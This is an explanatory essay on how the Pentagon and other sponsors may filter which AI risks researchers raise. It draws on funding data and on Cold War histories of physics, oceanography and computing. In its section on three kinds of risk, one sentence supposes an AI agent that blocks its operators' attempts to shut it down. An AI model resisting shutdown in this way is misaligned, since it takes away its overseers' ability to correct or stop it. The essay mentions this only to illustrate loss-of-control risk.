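# How defense and other sponsors shape which AI risks researchers raise

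## Who pays for AI research and how money can filter a warning

Organizations with a stake in the results pay for much of the research on artificial intelligence (AI). The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) was arguably the field's first major investor and remains a large one. Technology companies, civilian government agencies and private donors now fund AI research too. Each is a sponsor, meaning anyone who pays for research or buys its product and can stop paying.

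The researchers who take this money are often the first people who can see what could go wrong with the systems they build. After the Second World War, when military agencies paid for much of physics, physicists faced the question of whether depending on sponsors affects which dangers researchers raise. The question matters again because governments and the public rely on AI researchers for warnings about AI.

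### The current mix of funders

The data on university funding are fairly good, because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, surveys universities every year. For fiscal year 2024, NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* lists $2.60 billion of federal money for university computer science. The Pentagon supplied 44% of that, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest civilian funder of the subject, supplied 35%. Across all fields, the Pentagon's share of federal money was 16%, so computer scientists depend on Pentagon money far more than most academics do. A companion table, NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, adds the money from outside the federal government.

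| Source of money for university computer science, fiscal year 2024 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 1,151 | 29% |
| National Science Foundation | 910 | 23% |
| Other federal agencies | 536 | 14% |
| Universities' own funds | 857 | 22% |
| Business | 188 | 5% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 110 | 3% |
| State and local government, and all others | 204 | 5% |

NCSES does not separate AI from the rest of computer science. Some AI work is also counted under other fields, notably electrical engineering, where the Pentagon provided 60% of federal money.

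Some institutions depend on one sponsor much more than national averages suggest. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites a 2023 figure from Carnegie Mellon University, a leading center of AI research, that put the Pentagon's share of its research funding at 42%. The local newsroom PublicSource reported nearly the same share for fiscal year 2022, almost $200 million out of $466 million. But the table in NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, financed by the Department of Defense* lists only $121 million of Pentagon research at Carnegie Mellon in fiscal year 2023, $74 million of it in computer science. The gap probably comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a research center that the university runs for the Pentagon and some counts may leave out. According to Carnegie Mellon's *From Investment to Impact* (2025), the institute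 alone brought in $165 million in fiscal year 2025, or 30% of the university's revenue from sponsored projects. A department on the main campus may therefore get much less than 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, or much more.

A university spokesperson told PublicSource that faculty choose whether to seek this money. Illah Nourbakhsh, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who has avoided it, said that many colleagues cannot do the same because they have to raise their own research funds. The university also faces financial pressure. Its president has described a "marked decline" in the pipeline of new federal awards, and Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported that the university had paused merit raises, limited hiring and cut staff in some units.

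More money is spent on AI research outside universities, but it is less well measured. Companies do most of their AI research in their own laboratories, which the NCSES survey does not cover. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who urge their fellow AI researchers to refuse military money, report in *The implicated scientist* (2026) that large technology companies contribute about a quarter of the papers at academic AI conferences, which gives a rough sense of the companies' role. Donors' share is even harder to estimate, because the $110 million in the table covers nonprofit organizations of every kind and leaves out whatever they give to research groups outside universities.

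The Pentagon's own spending plans have grown very fast. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in fiscal year 2027, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that it would build over several years. Under another heading, it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier, it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that does not cover quite the same things.

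Much of this money would buy equipment and software rather than fund research. The request for all of science and technology, of which AI is one part, was $25.7 billion. These figures are also only requests. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy in a part of the budget that needs a separate bill. Lackey (2026), whose employer sells AI planning software to the military, notes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that by July leading Republican appropriators doubted such a bill would come. The Pentagon wanted more than $70 billion in all for drones and counter-drone systems, but the bill summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion.

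Nobody outside the government can calculate the Pentagon's total spending on AI. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Toh and Ayoub (2026) explain that AI is a component of many larger programs and that intelligence units may classify their spending. Published estimates therefore differ. From 2022 to 2023, Widder and colleagues cite a near tripling of defense spending on AI, while Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite a sixteenfold rise in the potential value of that spending.

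The categories also overlap. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents. A researcher at one of those companies who worries about military use now has two sponsors to consider, their employer and the Pentagon.

### Three kinds of risk

A sponsor has reason to welcome some worries about AI more than others, so it helps to separate them.

Reliability risk is the danger that an AI system fails at the task its owner gave it. For example, according to Toh and Ayoub, the autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam.

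Use risk is the danger that a system does harm by working as its owner intends. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a standoff over whether the company could bar the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for operating autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Surveillance is the clearer example of use risk, because a model that sifts citizens' personal data accurately threatens their privacy more than one that does it badly.

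Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its developers and users did not choose and cannot correct. For example, an AI agent told to keep a computer network running might find that the best way to do so is to block its operators' attempts to shut it down.

A military sponsor has clear reasons to pay for work on reliability. A drone that misidentifies its target wastes money and endangers the sponsor's own troops, and the researcher who finds the fault can usually propose a repair. Better engineering doesn't fix risks that come from how a system is used, and may even increase the harm. The obvious remedy is to limit what the sponsor may do with the system it paid for. Loss of control has something in common with both kinds of risk. No commander wants a weapon that ignores orders, but the remedy may be to wait, which a sponsor who believes it is in a race will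 not want to do.

This argument rests on incentives, and it could mislead in either direction. The Pentagon has obligations under the laws of war, which give it some reason to fund research on how soldiers use AI. It also does not always welcome bad news about reliability. Toh and Ayoub report that it has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm.

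### Where a concern can be lost

A hypothetical computer scientist at an American university writes software that recognizes people in drone footage. She begins to suspect that the same software would let a government follow everyone in a city at little cost. This is a use risk, and there are many steps between her suspicion and anyone else hearing of it.

A researcher's concern about the harms of surveillance may never become a project. Funding agencies announce what they want in solicitations, which are published calls for research proposals. If no solicitation mentions those harms, she will probably study something that has a budget, even though nobody has told her to keep quiet or altered a result. This is called an agenda effect, which means that funding changes which questions researchers study, whether or not it changes any answer.

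Suppose she applies anyway. She can present the work as a study of surveillance or of how tracking degrades in bad weather, and she can guess which a military reviewer would prefer. Calls for basic research, which a sponsor funds without a specific product in mind, can influence applicants in the same way. Widder and colleagues, who examined Pentagon solicitations from 2007 to 2023, quote a fellowship call for "blue sky" work that also had to be "related to long-term national security needs." If she chooses her wording to meet the call's criteria, that is still the agenda effect. Self-censorship means leaving a concern unvoiced because of what the sponsor might do, as when she deletes a paragraph on surveillance that the criteria would have allowed because she fears the reviewers.

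An agency might turn down a researcher who worries about an AI risk and fund a colleague who never had that worry. The colleague hires students, some of whom become professors and reviewers. Ten years later the field has more people like the colleague and fewer like the researcher the agency rejected, though nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect resembles an agenda effect, except that the money affects which questions get asked only by changing who works in the field.

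If she does win a grant, she will want the software that the military uses and the footage it processes to test her suspicion. Contractors often treat such material as their property, and Toh and Ayoub doubt that even the Pentagon can always get what it needs to monitor performance. The military also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. When no outsider can get the data, the question goes unstudied, which is again an agenda effect. If the sponsor gave her access and then withdrew it after an unwelcome result, that would be suppression, which means blocking, delaying, softening or punishing a finding or warning that a researcher has already made.

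She might instead apply for a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information. She could then learn far more, but she would be able to publish far less. If an official forbids her to release a finding, that is suppression, even if the official has a good reason, such as keeping a weakness from an enemy. She may also begin to censor herself, holding back remarks that no rule forbids because she could lose the clearance.

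Publication rules can vary within a single institution. Widder and colleagues note that Carnegie Mellon by default requires that its researchers be free to publish Pentagon-funded work, but permits restricted work in its "semi-autonomous units" and, by exception, in academic departments. A sponsor that uses such a restriction to delay a researcher's paper or have its conclusion toned down is suppressing the work. It is self-censorship if the researcher tones down the conclusion before the sponsor has seen it.

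The last point at which money can filter a warning comes after publication, when the sponsor may decline to renew the researcher's grant. If the paper was the reason, this is suppression by punishment, but grants end all the time and she may never find out. Colleagues who believe she was punished, rightly or wrongly, may then censor themselves, even if they have never dealt with the sponsor. Junior researchers have the most to fear. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia observe that early-career researchers work under tight constraints and that foreign students may run additional risks. They are writing about protest against military work, but an unwelcome publication could plausibly expose the same people in the same way.

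### Why the question is hard

Suppression tends to leave evidence, such as a letter, a rejected draft or a researcher with a grievance, while self-censorship leaves almost none. An agenda effect leaves a gap in the literature, but the gap may only mean that nobody found the question interesting. A short list of suppressed warnings therefore proves little. We would expect one if sponsors were tolerant, but also if most concerns disappeared before anyone wrote them down.

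Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Nourbakhsh told PublicSource that some faculty consider their defense research a patriotic duty, and they would presumably seek Pentagon money whether or not it affected their opinions. If researchers with military grants raise fewer use risks than others, the grants may have changed what they say, or the researchers may already have held those views. Researchers can also influence sponsors. Widder and colleagues describe "mutual enlistment," in which agencies steer academics while the academics' promises shape what the agencies want. The most convincing evidence would come from following the same researchers through a change of funding, or from comparing similar researchers with and without defense funding. Such studies are rare, and most of the argument has relied on archives, testimony and individual cases.

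People hold four main views of that record. Some historians believe military money redirected the science itself, so that researchers became interested in what the military found useful. Others reply that scientists kept control of their work and took the money for research they wanted to do anyway. Some people defend the inside adviser, a scientist who advises a sponsor from a position of trust and often with secret information, because they believe officials act on warnings from people who know the facts and have earned the right to be heard. Others defend the outside critic, a scientist who takes no money from the sponsor concerned and argues in public, because they believe only someone the sponsor cannot punish will say that a program should not exist.

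## The case that military money redirected the science

Historians who believe that military money redirected American science start from its scale. In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), the historian Paul Forman gathered every figure he could find on the growth of American physics, from society memberships to research budgets. David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went through the results in a lecture. Spending on basic research in physics grew by a factor of 25 between the eve of the Second World War and the mid-1950s. Defense agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Their share rose slightly even though the United States had set up a civilian funder, the NSF, in 1950.

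These percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defense agency. It was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. The AEC also paid for most of the country's large particle accelerators, so the figures do not mean that military officers picked the experiments. Even so, an academic physicist in 1954 had almost no other source of funding. The Pentagon's 29% share of university computer science funding today is small by comparison.

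### Physics and the maser

Forman's main example is quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. A maser amplifies microwaves by drawing energy from excited molecules, and a laser does the same with light. The field owed much to radar. During the war, engineers moved radar to shorter wavelengths and found that water vapor in the air absorbed the signal. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* connects this problem with the rise of microwave spectroscopy, the study of how molecules absorb microwaves. Galison's *Physics between War and Peace* describes how university physicists also inherited surplus military equipment. Charles Townes, who led the invention of the maser, served on committees of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's main funder of academic science. The summary of his oral history in AIP's *Charles Townes* lists the maser concept among the results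 of that committee work.

Military interest could also slow a field. In 1959 the Pentagon classified a million-dollar project to build the first laser. According to *The First Time the Laser Was Classified* in Optics & Photonics News, the classification delayed both the Pentagon's research agency and its rival, Bell Labs.

Forman thought physicists had drifted away from trying to understand the laws of nature and toward "gadgeteering," his term for a preoccupation with technical feats. He also thought they had lost control of their subject while believing they were still in charge. Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), quote Forman's charge that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had." Forman wrote that their military patrons valued the work only as an instrument.

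Kaiser describes AEC decisions that suggest how physicists could have made this mistake. In 1948 the AEC's scientific advisers argued that research required only one accelerator of a powerful new class. The AEC built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. A 1951 memo based the number of additional accelerators on how many nuclear physicists wanted to use them, at five to a machine, for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. A physicist at one of these machines might have felt entirely free, but the AEC had reason to want a supply of trained people. In 1953, 75% of the physicists who finished PhDs with its support took jobs with it.

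This is good evidence of why the AEC paid, but weaker evidence of what physicists thought about. Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, examined the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics. She found that the people working on military devices were also pursuing foundational questions, and that for Marlan Scully, whom she studied most closely, each kind of work helped the other. Her findings do not contradict Forman's budget figures, but they make it hard to maintain that devices crowded out theory in the field he chose as his example.

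### Electronics and computing

In *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Stuart Leslie describes how military money changed MIT and Stanford as research for the armed forces grew in fields that included electronics, guidance systems and materials. The armed forces paid for new laboratories that the universities managed, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defense and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for military communications and ways of disrupting the enemy's. Leslie's view is that military technologies "defined the critical problems for the postwar generation," as quoted in *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), an Understanding Society essay on the book.

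Leslie's evidence is strongest on training. Thousands of graduate students and scientists passed through these laboratories, and he argues that national security requirements set the pattern for how MIT taught engineering. Someone who learned there what counts as a good problem could later choose military topics without pressure from a sponsor, so a grant could keep influencing what researchers studied after it ended.

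It is less clear what engineers would have studied instead. According to Understanding Society, Leslie's concern is that the research went in directions a more traditional university would not have chosen. The essay also raises the question of whether the same billions might have substantially eliminated famine, disease or global warming. That is a fair question about national budgets, but it does not show that anyone at MIT or Stanford had a famine project and could not get it funded.

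Computing is closer to the concerns of AI researchers. In a chapter excerpted by the programmer's podcast The Cache Flush (2023), the historian Paul Edwards calls the US armed forces the "single most important driver of digital computer development" from the early 1940s until the early 1960s. In his essay *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, he writes that computers were developed for uses including real-time control of automated forces, models of military situations and, eventually, "smart" weapons.

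The first chapter of Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) describes Operation Igloo White, in which the Air Force spread thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos during the Vietnam War. Some were shaped like twigs or animal droppings. Technicians in Thailand followed the signals on video displays controlled by IBM computers.

Edwards examines habits of thought as much as budgets. He believes that projects of this kind encouraged people to picture the world as a closed system that they could monitor and control with enough computing. He connects this picture to the "microworlds" of early AI, small simulated settings that contained only what the programmer had put there. He also traces how wartime psychology, cybernetics and AI led scientists to describe human minds as information machines, which made it easier to fit people into large technical systems. All this is better evidence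 of what the military encouraged than of what computer scientists gave up, because it doesn't show which projects the field would have pursued with other money.

### The ocean as the Navy needed to know it

In *Science on a Mission*, the historian Naomi Oreskes (2021) looks for what scientists failed to learn, using American oceanography as her case. It suits the purpose because the field was tiny before the Navy took an interest. Before the Second World War, no American made a living studying the ocean beyond coastal waters. In 1940 the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California launched its first expedition with a grant of $10,000, and its director begged his scientists not to stay away a day longer than planned. Submarine warfare then made the deep sea a battlefield, and the Navy became oceanography's principal sponsor.

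The Navy particularly wanted to understand how sound travels underwater, because ships and submarines use sound to find each other. Water temperature and salinity affect how sound travels. Jouvenet (2022) explains in *L’océan sous surveillance*, a review of the book, that the regions where sound carried well kept moving, so the Navy needed scientists to take detailed measurements and update them regularly. Oceanographers also mapped the seafloor and developed instruments that they could not otherwise have afforded.

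Some of this military work led to important discoveries in basic science. Henry Stommel took an interest in the thermocline, a layer in which the temperature changes rapidly with depth, because it interfered with sonar. Others who worked on deep currents had ignored it. His interest led to a model of deep-ocean circulation that Oreskes counts among the most important theoretical advances in twentieth-century oceanography.

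Marine life got much less attention. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible, to look for giant squid, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. The Navy refused. Jouvenet notes that the first observation of a giant squid in its natural habitat, by a Japanese team, made news only in 2005. Oreskes argues that Navy funding led oceanographers to think of the ocean mainly as a medium for sound and machines, and to forget that it was also an "abode of life."

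In the early 1960s a group of scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts asked the trustees to remove the director, who they thought cared more about the Navy's needs than about basic science. The trustees sided with the director, and the institution drove the group out. Woods Hole continued to concentrate on research that, in the director's words, "fit the mission profile." This looks like a selection effect as well as an agenda effect, since the scientists who stayed were presumably more comfortable with the Navy's priorities than those who left.

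Secrecy kept some findings from the people who could have used them. Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist who helped lay the foundations of plate tectonics, believed that classification was holding his science back and tried without success to get the Navy to release key data. In a review of Oreskes's *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge describe how oceanographers got around the rules by publishing coarser maps of the seafloor, which showed the general picture but not the details behind it. In 1966 the president of the American Geophysical Union complained that geoscientists drew conclusions from "limited data," even though they had collected more data than ever. Oreskes concludes that Navy secrecy delayed plate tectonics.

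Oreskes's most serious charge concerns the climate. In Jouvenet's account, the archives show that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any point from the 1950s through the 1970s. They would have been well placed to study it, since the ocean has a large role in the climate. Some expressed an interest, but little came of it because of the military agenda. Oreskes also asks where the oceanographers were while marine ecosystems were collapsing.

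Her book covers three institutions in detail, and Jouvenet admits he is somewhat puzzled that it draws such large conclusions from so few. He still finds them convincing because of the depth of the archival work. ONR's legal mandate also supports her view that the Navy set priorities. The office was required to support research that served the Navy, so officials who ignored the Navy's interests when awarding money would have been failing at their jobs. But they could still have taken a broad view of what might prove useful, and the mandate doesn't show how often good proposals were turned down.

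### From missing topics to missing warnings

Scientists can neglect a topic without failing to report a danger. The Navy's refusal to look for giant squid, for example, put nobody at risk. To establish that the public missed a warning because of a sponsor's money, a historian would have to identify a hazard that researchers saw, or would probably have seen if they had looked, and show that the money was one reason the public did not hear about it.

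Forman complains that physicists exchanged understanding for technique, and Leslie that universities took over the military's problems. Neither gives a case of physicists keeping quiet about weapons because they depended on weapons agencies. Someone could infer that they did, but funding shares and lists of laboratories cannot establish it. In the same years as the 96% and 98% figures, physicists argued, partly in public, over whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

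One can infer from Edwards's account that a researcher used to microworlds, which contain only what the programmer put in them, may not think to ask what an AI system will do when it meets something unexpected. This would help explain why researchers did not raise that risk, but other evidence would have to show that they did not. Failure in unexpected situations is also partly a reliability risk, which a military sponsor has reason to worry about. And military funding did not silence computer scientists altogether, since some of them publicly criticized the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program in the 1980s.

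Oreskes comes closest to documenting a missing warning in the case of underwater noise. Watkins and Ohnesorge highlight her point that the neglect of marine biology discouraged research on the harm that Navy technology did to sea life. Because the thermocline interfered with sonar, the Navy paid scientists to study it for years, but it had much less reason to pay for research on harm to whales, which is a use risk.

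The consequences became visible in the 1990s. As military money declined, a group of oceanographers proposed to measure ocean warming by timing loud sounds sent through the water, since temperature affects the speed of sound. Whale biologists and members of the public warned that the noise could harm marine mammals, including endangered species. The oceanographers had few ties with marine biologists, and *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that they could not produce credible evidence in their own defense. According to Jouvenet, they long attributed the opposition to scientific ignorance and emotion, even when the opponents were marine biologists, and a California court eventually ruled against them.

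The warning about noise came late, and from people outside the field that the Navy had paid for. Oreskes documents missing research and its effect on what oceanographers knew. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that they would have warned about noise decades earlier under another sponsor. A civilian agency in the 1950s might not have cared about noise and whales either.

On climate change, the gap in research is again better documented than the gap in warnings. The archives show that interest in the subject led to little research, which is an effect on the agenda, but they do not show what more research would have found or when anyone would have sounded an alarm. Issues in Science and Technology says that oceanographers, apart from a few visionaries, came late to climate change. The best known of these visionaries, Roger Revelle of Scripps, had been one of oceanography's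 most effective advocates with the Navy.

The clearest example of a scientist playing down a hazard has little to do with the military. The civilian Department of Energy funded Charles Hollister, a geologist and dean at Woods Hole, to study whether the United States could bury nuclear waste under the seabed. After the government chose disposal on land, he kept lobbying for the seabed. Watkins and Ohnesorge write that he disputed or disregarded evidence that seafloor movement would make the plan unsafe, or at least subject to major uncertainties. A decision in his favor would presumably have brought in more research money. The case suggests that researchers may understate a risk when their funding depends on a particular answer, whoever the sponsor is. But Hollister was by then arguing against the government's decision, so he was hardly trying to please his sponsor.

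None of these examples shows the Navy blocking a completed finding of danger to the public. Oreskes does describe suppression, but the Navy was withholding seafloor data for military reasons. Hess voiced his concern to the officials who could have acted on it, and they did not release the data. As evidence about AI, these histories are therefore good evidence for agenda effects, some evidence for selection effects and little evidence for self-censorship about dangers.

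### The science that nobody did

Even the claim about topics is hard to test, because nobody can observe the science that would have existed without the money. Daniel Kevles, Forman's main critic, concluded that historians should not argue about that science at all. Oreskes accepts that nobody can prove that scientists would have made an advance under other circumstances, but thinks a historian can judge how likely it was.

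Refused proposals are Oreskes's most direct evidence. Aldrich had a plan to look for giant squid, and the submersible existed. This is much stronger evidence than a historian's judgment, decades later, about what oceanographers should have studied. But every sponsor refuses some good proposals. Showing that the Navy was worse for marine biology than another sponsor would have been requires comparing their decisions, and Oreskes deliberately did not compare the Navy with other patrons such as industry.

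Complaints from the time are also useful, because hindsight cannot explain them. Hess said that secrecy was holding back his science before plate tectonics was established, and the Woods Hole rebels objected while the Navy was still funding their work. Hess and the rebels had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew the work firsthand.

Favorable testimony needs the same caution. Around 2000 ONR commissioned interviews with scientists it had supported, and most praised it for funding basic research. Oreskes found that many had played down the military purpose of their work and that some had lied about it. She calls this painting projects white, in contrast to the familiar joke that scientists painted their projects blue to please the Navy. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that if dependence on one funder changes how scientists describe their own motives, asking them will not settle how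 much the sponsor influenced them.

The judgment also depends on what would have replaced Navy funding. If nothing had, oceanographers in 1965 would probably have had no submersible in which to look for squid. Few Woods Hole scientists could think of much scientific use for such a vessel while it was being planned, but it later took researchers to hydrothermal vents and the unsuspected life around them. Oreskes's case is stronger if the alternative is a civilian agency with as much money and wider interests, though American oceanographers had no such agency in the early Cold War.

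Kaiser instead compared classrooms that taught quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, under different conditions. In the 1930s American physicists expected students to discuss what the theory's paradoxes meant. By the 1950s most courses had dropped such questions in favor of calculation, a change consistent with Forman's argument about physicists with practical-minded patrons.

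Kaiser found that class size explained the change better. In the mid-1950s, graduate courses that gave interpretation about 13% of their material had about 13 students on average, while those that gave it less than 3% had about 39. He found no correlation between a department's style of teaching and where its students went to work. Canada and Britain had similar growth in enrollment and similar textbooks. In western Europe, where there was little enrollment pressure, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

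Kaiser therefore criticizes Forman for "dollar determinism," by which he means treating money as an explanation without showing how it affects ideas. The money is still relevant, however, because defense policy helped fill the classrooms. In 1950 officials were already discussing physicists as a wartime resource to stockpile. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Congress provided $1 billion for education in 1958 and restricted it to fields it considered useful for defense.

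A hiring decision at Berkeley in the mid-1950s shows how this could affect research as well as teaching. A committee there decided that a physicist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory would not be particularly valuable to the department. It explained that such work did not readily provide topics for PhD theses, and the department had a very large number of graduate students to supervise. No sponsor had objected to the subject.

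## The case that scientists kept control of their work

The physicists on the Berkeley committee made that decision themselves, for reasons related to running a large department. Historians who believe scientists kept control of their work see many Cold War choices the same way, and think physicists had more influence over the military than the budget figures suggest.

### The idea of a true physics

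In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles agrees with Forman about who was paying. By the late 1940s the US government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, and the Korean War raised that spending permanently. But he denies, in the article's 1990 version, that the military "seduced American physicists from, so to speak, a 'true basic physics.'"

The logical part of this objection is that a historian can't say money diverted physics without knowing where it would otherwise have gone, and physics has no natural course. By this reasoning, if physicists chose to work on masers, that work was part of physics. Physicists also had patrons before the war, such as the Rockefeller Foundation, and few people call the physics of the 1930s distorted for that reason.

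The two sides also use different comparisons. Forman's side compares military-funded physics with what physics would have been if the same money had come from a sponsor with other interests. Kevles compares it with physics without the military money, and by that standard physicists gained a great deal. He points out that particle physics flourished in these years alongside quantum electronics and microelectronics, which had direct military uses, and he describes the result as a diversification of physics.

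This is a good answer to the charge that physics became less pure, but it doesn't rule out that sponsors influenced which topics scientists studied. The Navy paid for far more work on sonar than on whales, and we can see that without a theory of what true oceanography is.

### Physicists as makers of the security state

Kevles also disputes that physicists were captives. Civilian scientists advised the government on weapons throughout this period, and in 1951 a new Science Advisory Committee gave them access to the White House. Kevles writes that they helped speed up the country's missile program through the committee. Scientists who helped decide which weapons the country would build were not just carrying out the military's wishes.

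The summer studies are probably the best evidence that scientists kept control of their work. From 1948, a few dozen leading scientists, mostly physicists, would spend two or three months together on one major defense problem. Holbrow, in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, writes that some of the resulting projects reshaped American defenses extensively, "sometimes against the wishes of the military." In 1952, for example, scientists in a study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory urged the government to build a chain of radars across the Arctic to warn of Soviet bombers. Air Force leaders feared the radars would take money from their bombers, but President Truman approved the plan.

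Scientists could also do secret and open work at the same time. Physics Today's *Cold war science* describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's research on the history of nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light interacts with matter. The field grew out of the prospect, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders combined secret studies for government contractors with open research at elite universities. The example can support either side of the debate, since the physicists shaped the field to their own taste but started it because of a possible weapon.

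Physics Today also reports that half of ONR's research and development money went to nonmilitary research. That figure is hard to trust because Oreskes found that many scientists ONR had funded played down the military purpose of their work.

Kevles's account makes it less likely that physicists kept quiet because they were powerless. But it suggests they may have kept quiet because they had a stake in the success of their own proposals. A physicist who has proposed a radar line or a missile may be slow to see its flaws, even if no official could harm him.

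### How ARPA made a grant

The history of computing shows in more detail who made the decisions. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the government provided roughly three-quarters of the funding for the early computer field. The most important source for academic computer scientists was the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which operated from 1962 to 1986. IPTO was part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had set up in 1958 and renamed DARPA in 1972.

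The historians Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill describe the office in *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996). In the 1960s a grant there usually went through these steps:

1. ARPA hired an active researcher to run the office for a few years. The first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had taught at MIT and worked on computing at a private firm.
2. The director, or a program manager under him, visited laboratories, talked to people he trusted and decided which problems deserved money.
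3. A researcher whom the manager had encouraged wrote a proposal, which could start as a short memo.
4. The manager wrote an internal order that described the work, its cost and its value to defense. ARPA's director could approve it quickly, and no outside panel scored it.
5. A military contracting office, often ONR, signed the contract and handled the paperwork. The manager followed progress through visits and meetings, and could keep the money coming for years.

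Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, began with a conversation on a train. In November 1962, on the way home from a conference, Licklider and Robert Fano, an MIT engineer, discussed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Fano wrote a short memo about it, and by the following year MIT had a contract worth about $2 million.

Two accounts of DARPA's IPTO suggest that academics were not simply taking orders from officers. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, credits the office's success largely to its managers, who were capable members of the research community with unusual freedom. The results included early computer networks and interactive graphics, and he thinks AI research "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* goes further and describes scientists working inside the office as leaders in the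 creation of computer science.

Yet according to Norberg, managers had that freedom only "within the context of DARPA's mission." They chose programs to remove bottlenecks in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and direct their forces. The office did not offer general support for computing. Computer scientists and commanders both wanted machines that would respond to them at once. Because the two groups wanted much the same thing, the 1960s record is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had disagreed.

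Light review also had a drawback. According to *The DARPA Model*, the agency's program managers collect ideas from the technical community and make the funding decisions themselves. A presentation from the think tank ITIF quotes a complaint from the 1990s that peer review at the NSF tends to fund "the lowest common denominator." A single manager can back a strange idea that a panel would reject, but he can just as easily pass over a researcher whose doubts annoy him, with no panel to overrule him. If managers fund people who share their enthusiasm, the funded researchers will be enthusiastic because of how they were selected, even if they are free to direct their own work.

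DARPA paid for the study behind Norberg and O'Neill's book, which drew heavily on interviews with people who had run the office or received its money. The book's account of how grants worked fits the contracts and memos, but researchers who failed to get money had less chance to give their accounts.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, added a clause to the bill that authorized military spending. It barred the Pentagon from paying for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to support civilian science, so that universities would depend less on the military.

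The strict rule lasted only a year. In 1970 Congress changed the wording to require only a "potential relationship," as judged by the Secretary of Defense. Officials still became more careful. The statement of military value in an ARPA order had been fairly easy to write, but managers now had to expect someone to check it. In 1972 ARPA handed its university materials laboratories to the NSF. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed AI researchers to say what their work would do for the military and how to measure its success. Basic research in AI became harder to fund, and several laboratories moved toward applications.

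The amendment was only one cause of this. Kaiser describes an internal Pentagon audit, also completed in 1969, which concluded that paying for physics PhDs unrelated to defense had been a terrible investment. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, reports that Pentagon support for basic research fell by nearly half in constant dollars between its peak in 1965–66 and the mid-1970s. The peak came years before Mansfield's clause, so the clause cannot have started the decline.

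Many of the same computer scientists worked in the same laboratories in 1968 and 1975, presumably with similar curiosity. Between those years their sponsor changed its terms, whatever the mix of causes, and that changed what they could get money for. Their earlier freedom was real, but it depended on the permission of officials and Congress. Some researchers kept their projects going by describing them in more military language, which suggests they still had some freedom.

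The amendment probably also forced researchers who stayed with the Pentagon to tie their work to it more closely, which Mansfield did not want. Those who left for the NSF did become less dependent on the Pentagon.

### What silence would mean

If researchers set the agenda, their silence about a risk is evidence of what they thought about it. ARPA's computer scientists published little about mass surveillance or automated warfare in the 1960s. On this view, the simplest explanation is that most of them gave these dangers little thought or found them unconvincing. If so, they would have said much the same under a different sponsor, and anyone who wanted more warnings would have had to change the researchers' minds.

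This inference needs an extra step, because choosing a technical problem is different from criticizing how the sponsor uses the results. A military agency loses little if a computer scientist studies graphics instead of networks, but it may lose a whole program if the same person persuades Congress that the program is dangerous. An agency could easily let researchers choose their own problems and still resent their criticism.

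A Cold War physicist might have chosen his own research topic and still been afraid to sign a petition. In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, the historian Jessica Wang studies scientists who faced loyalty investigations, security checks and the House Committee on Un-American Activities in the decade after World War II. She finds that anticommunism stifled the politics of science. The pressure came largely from politicians and security officials, and funding agencies did not control all of it.

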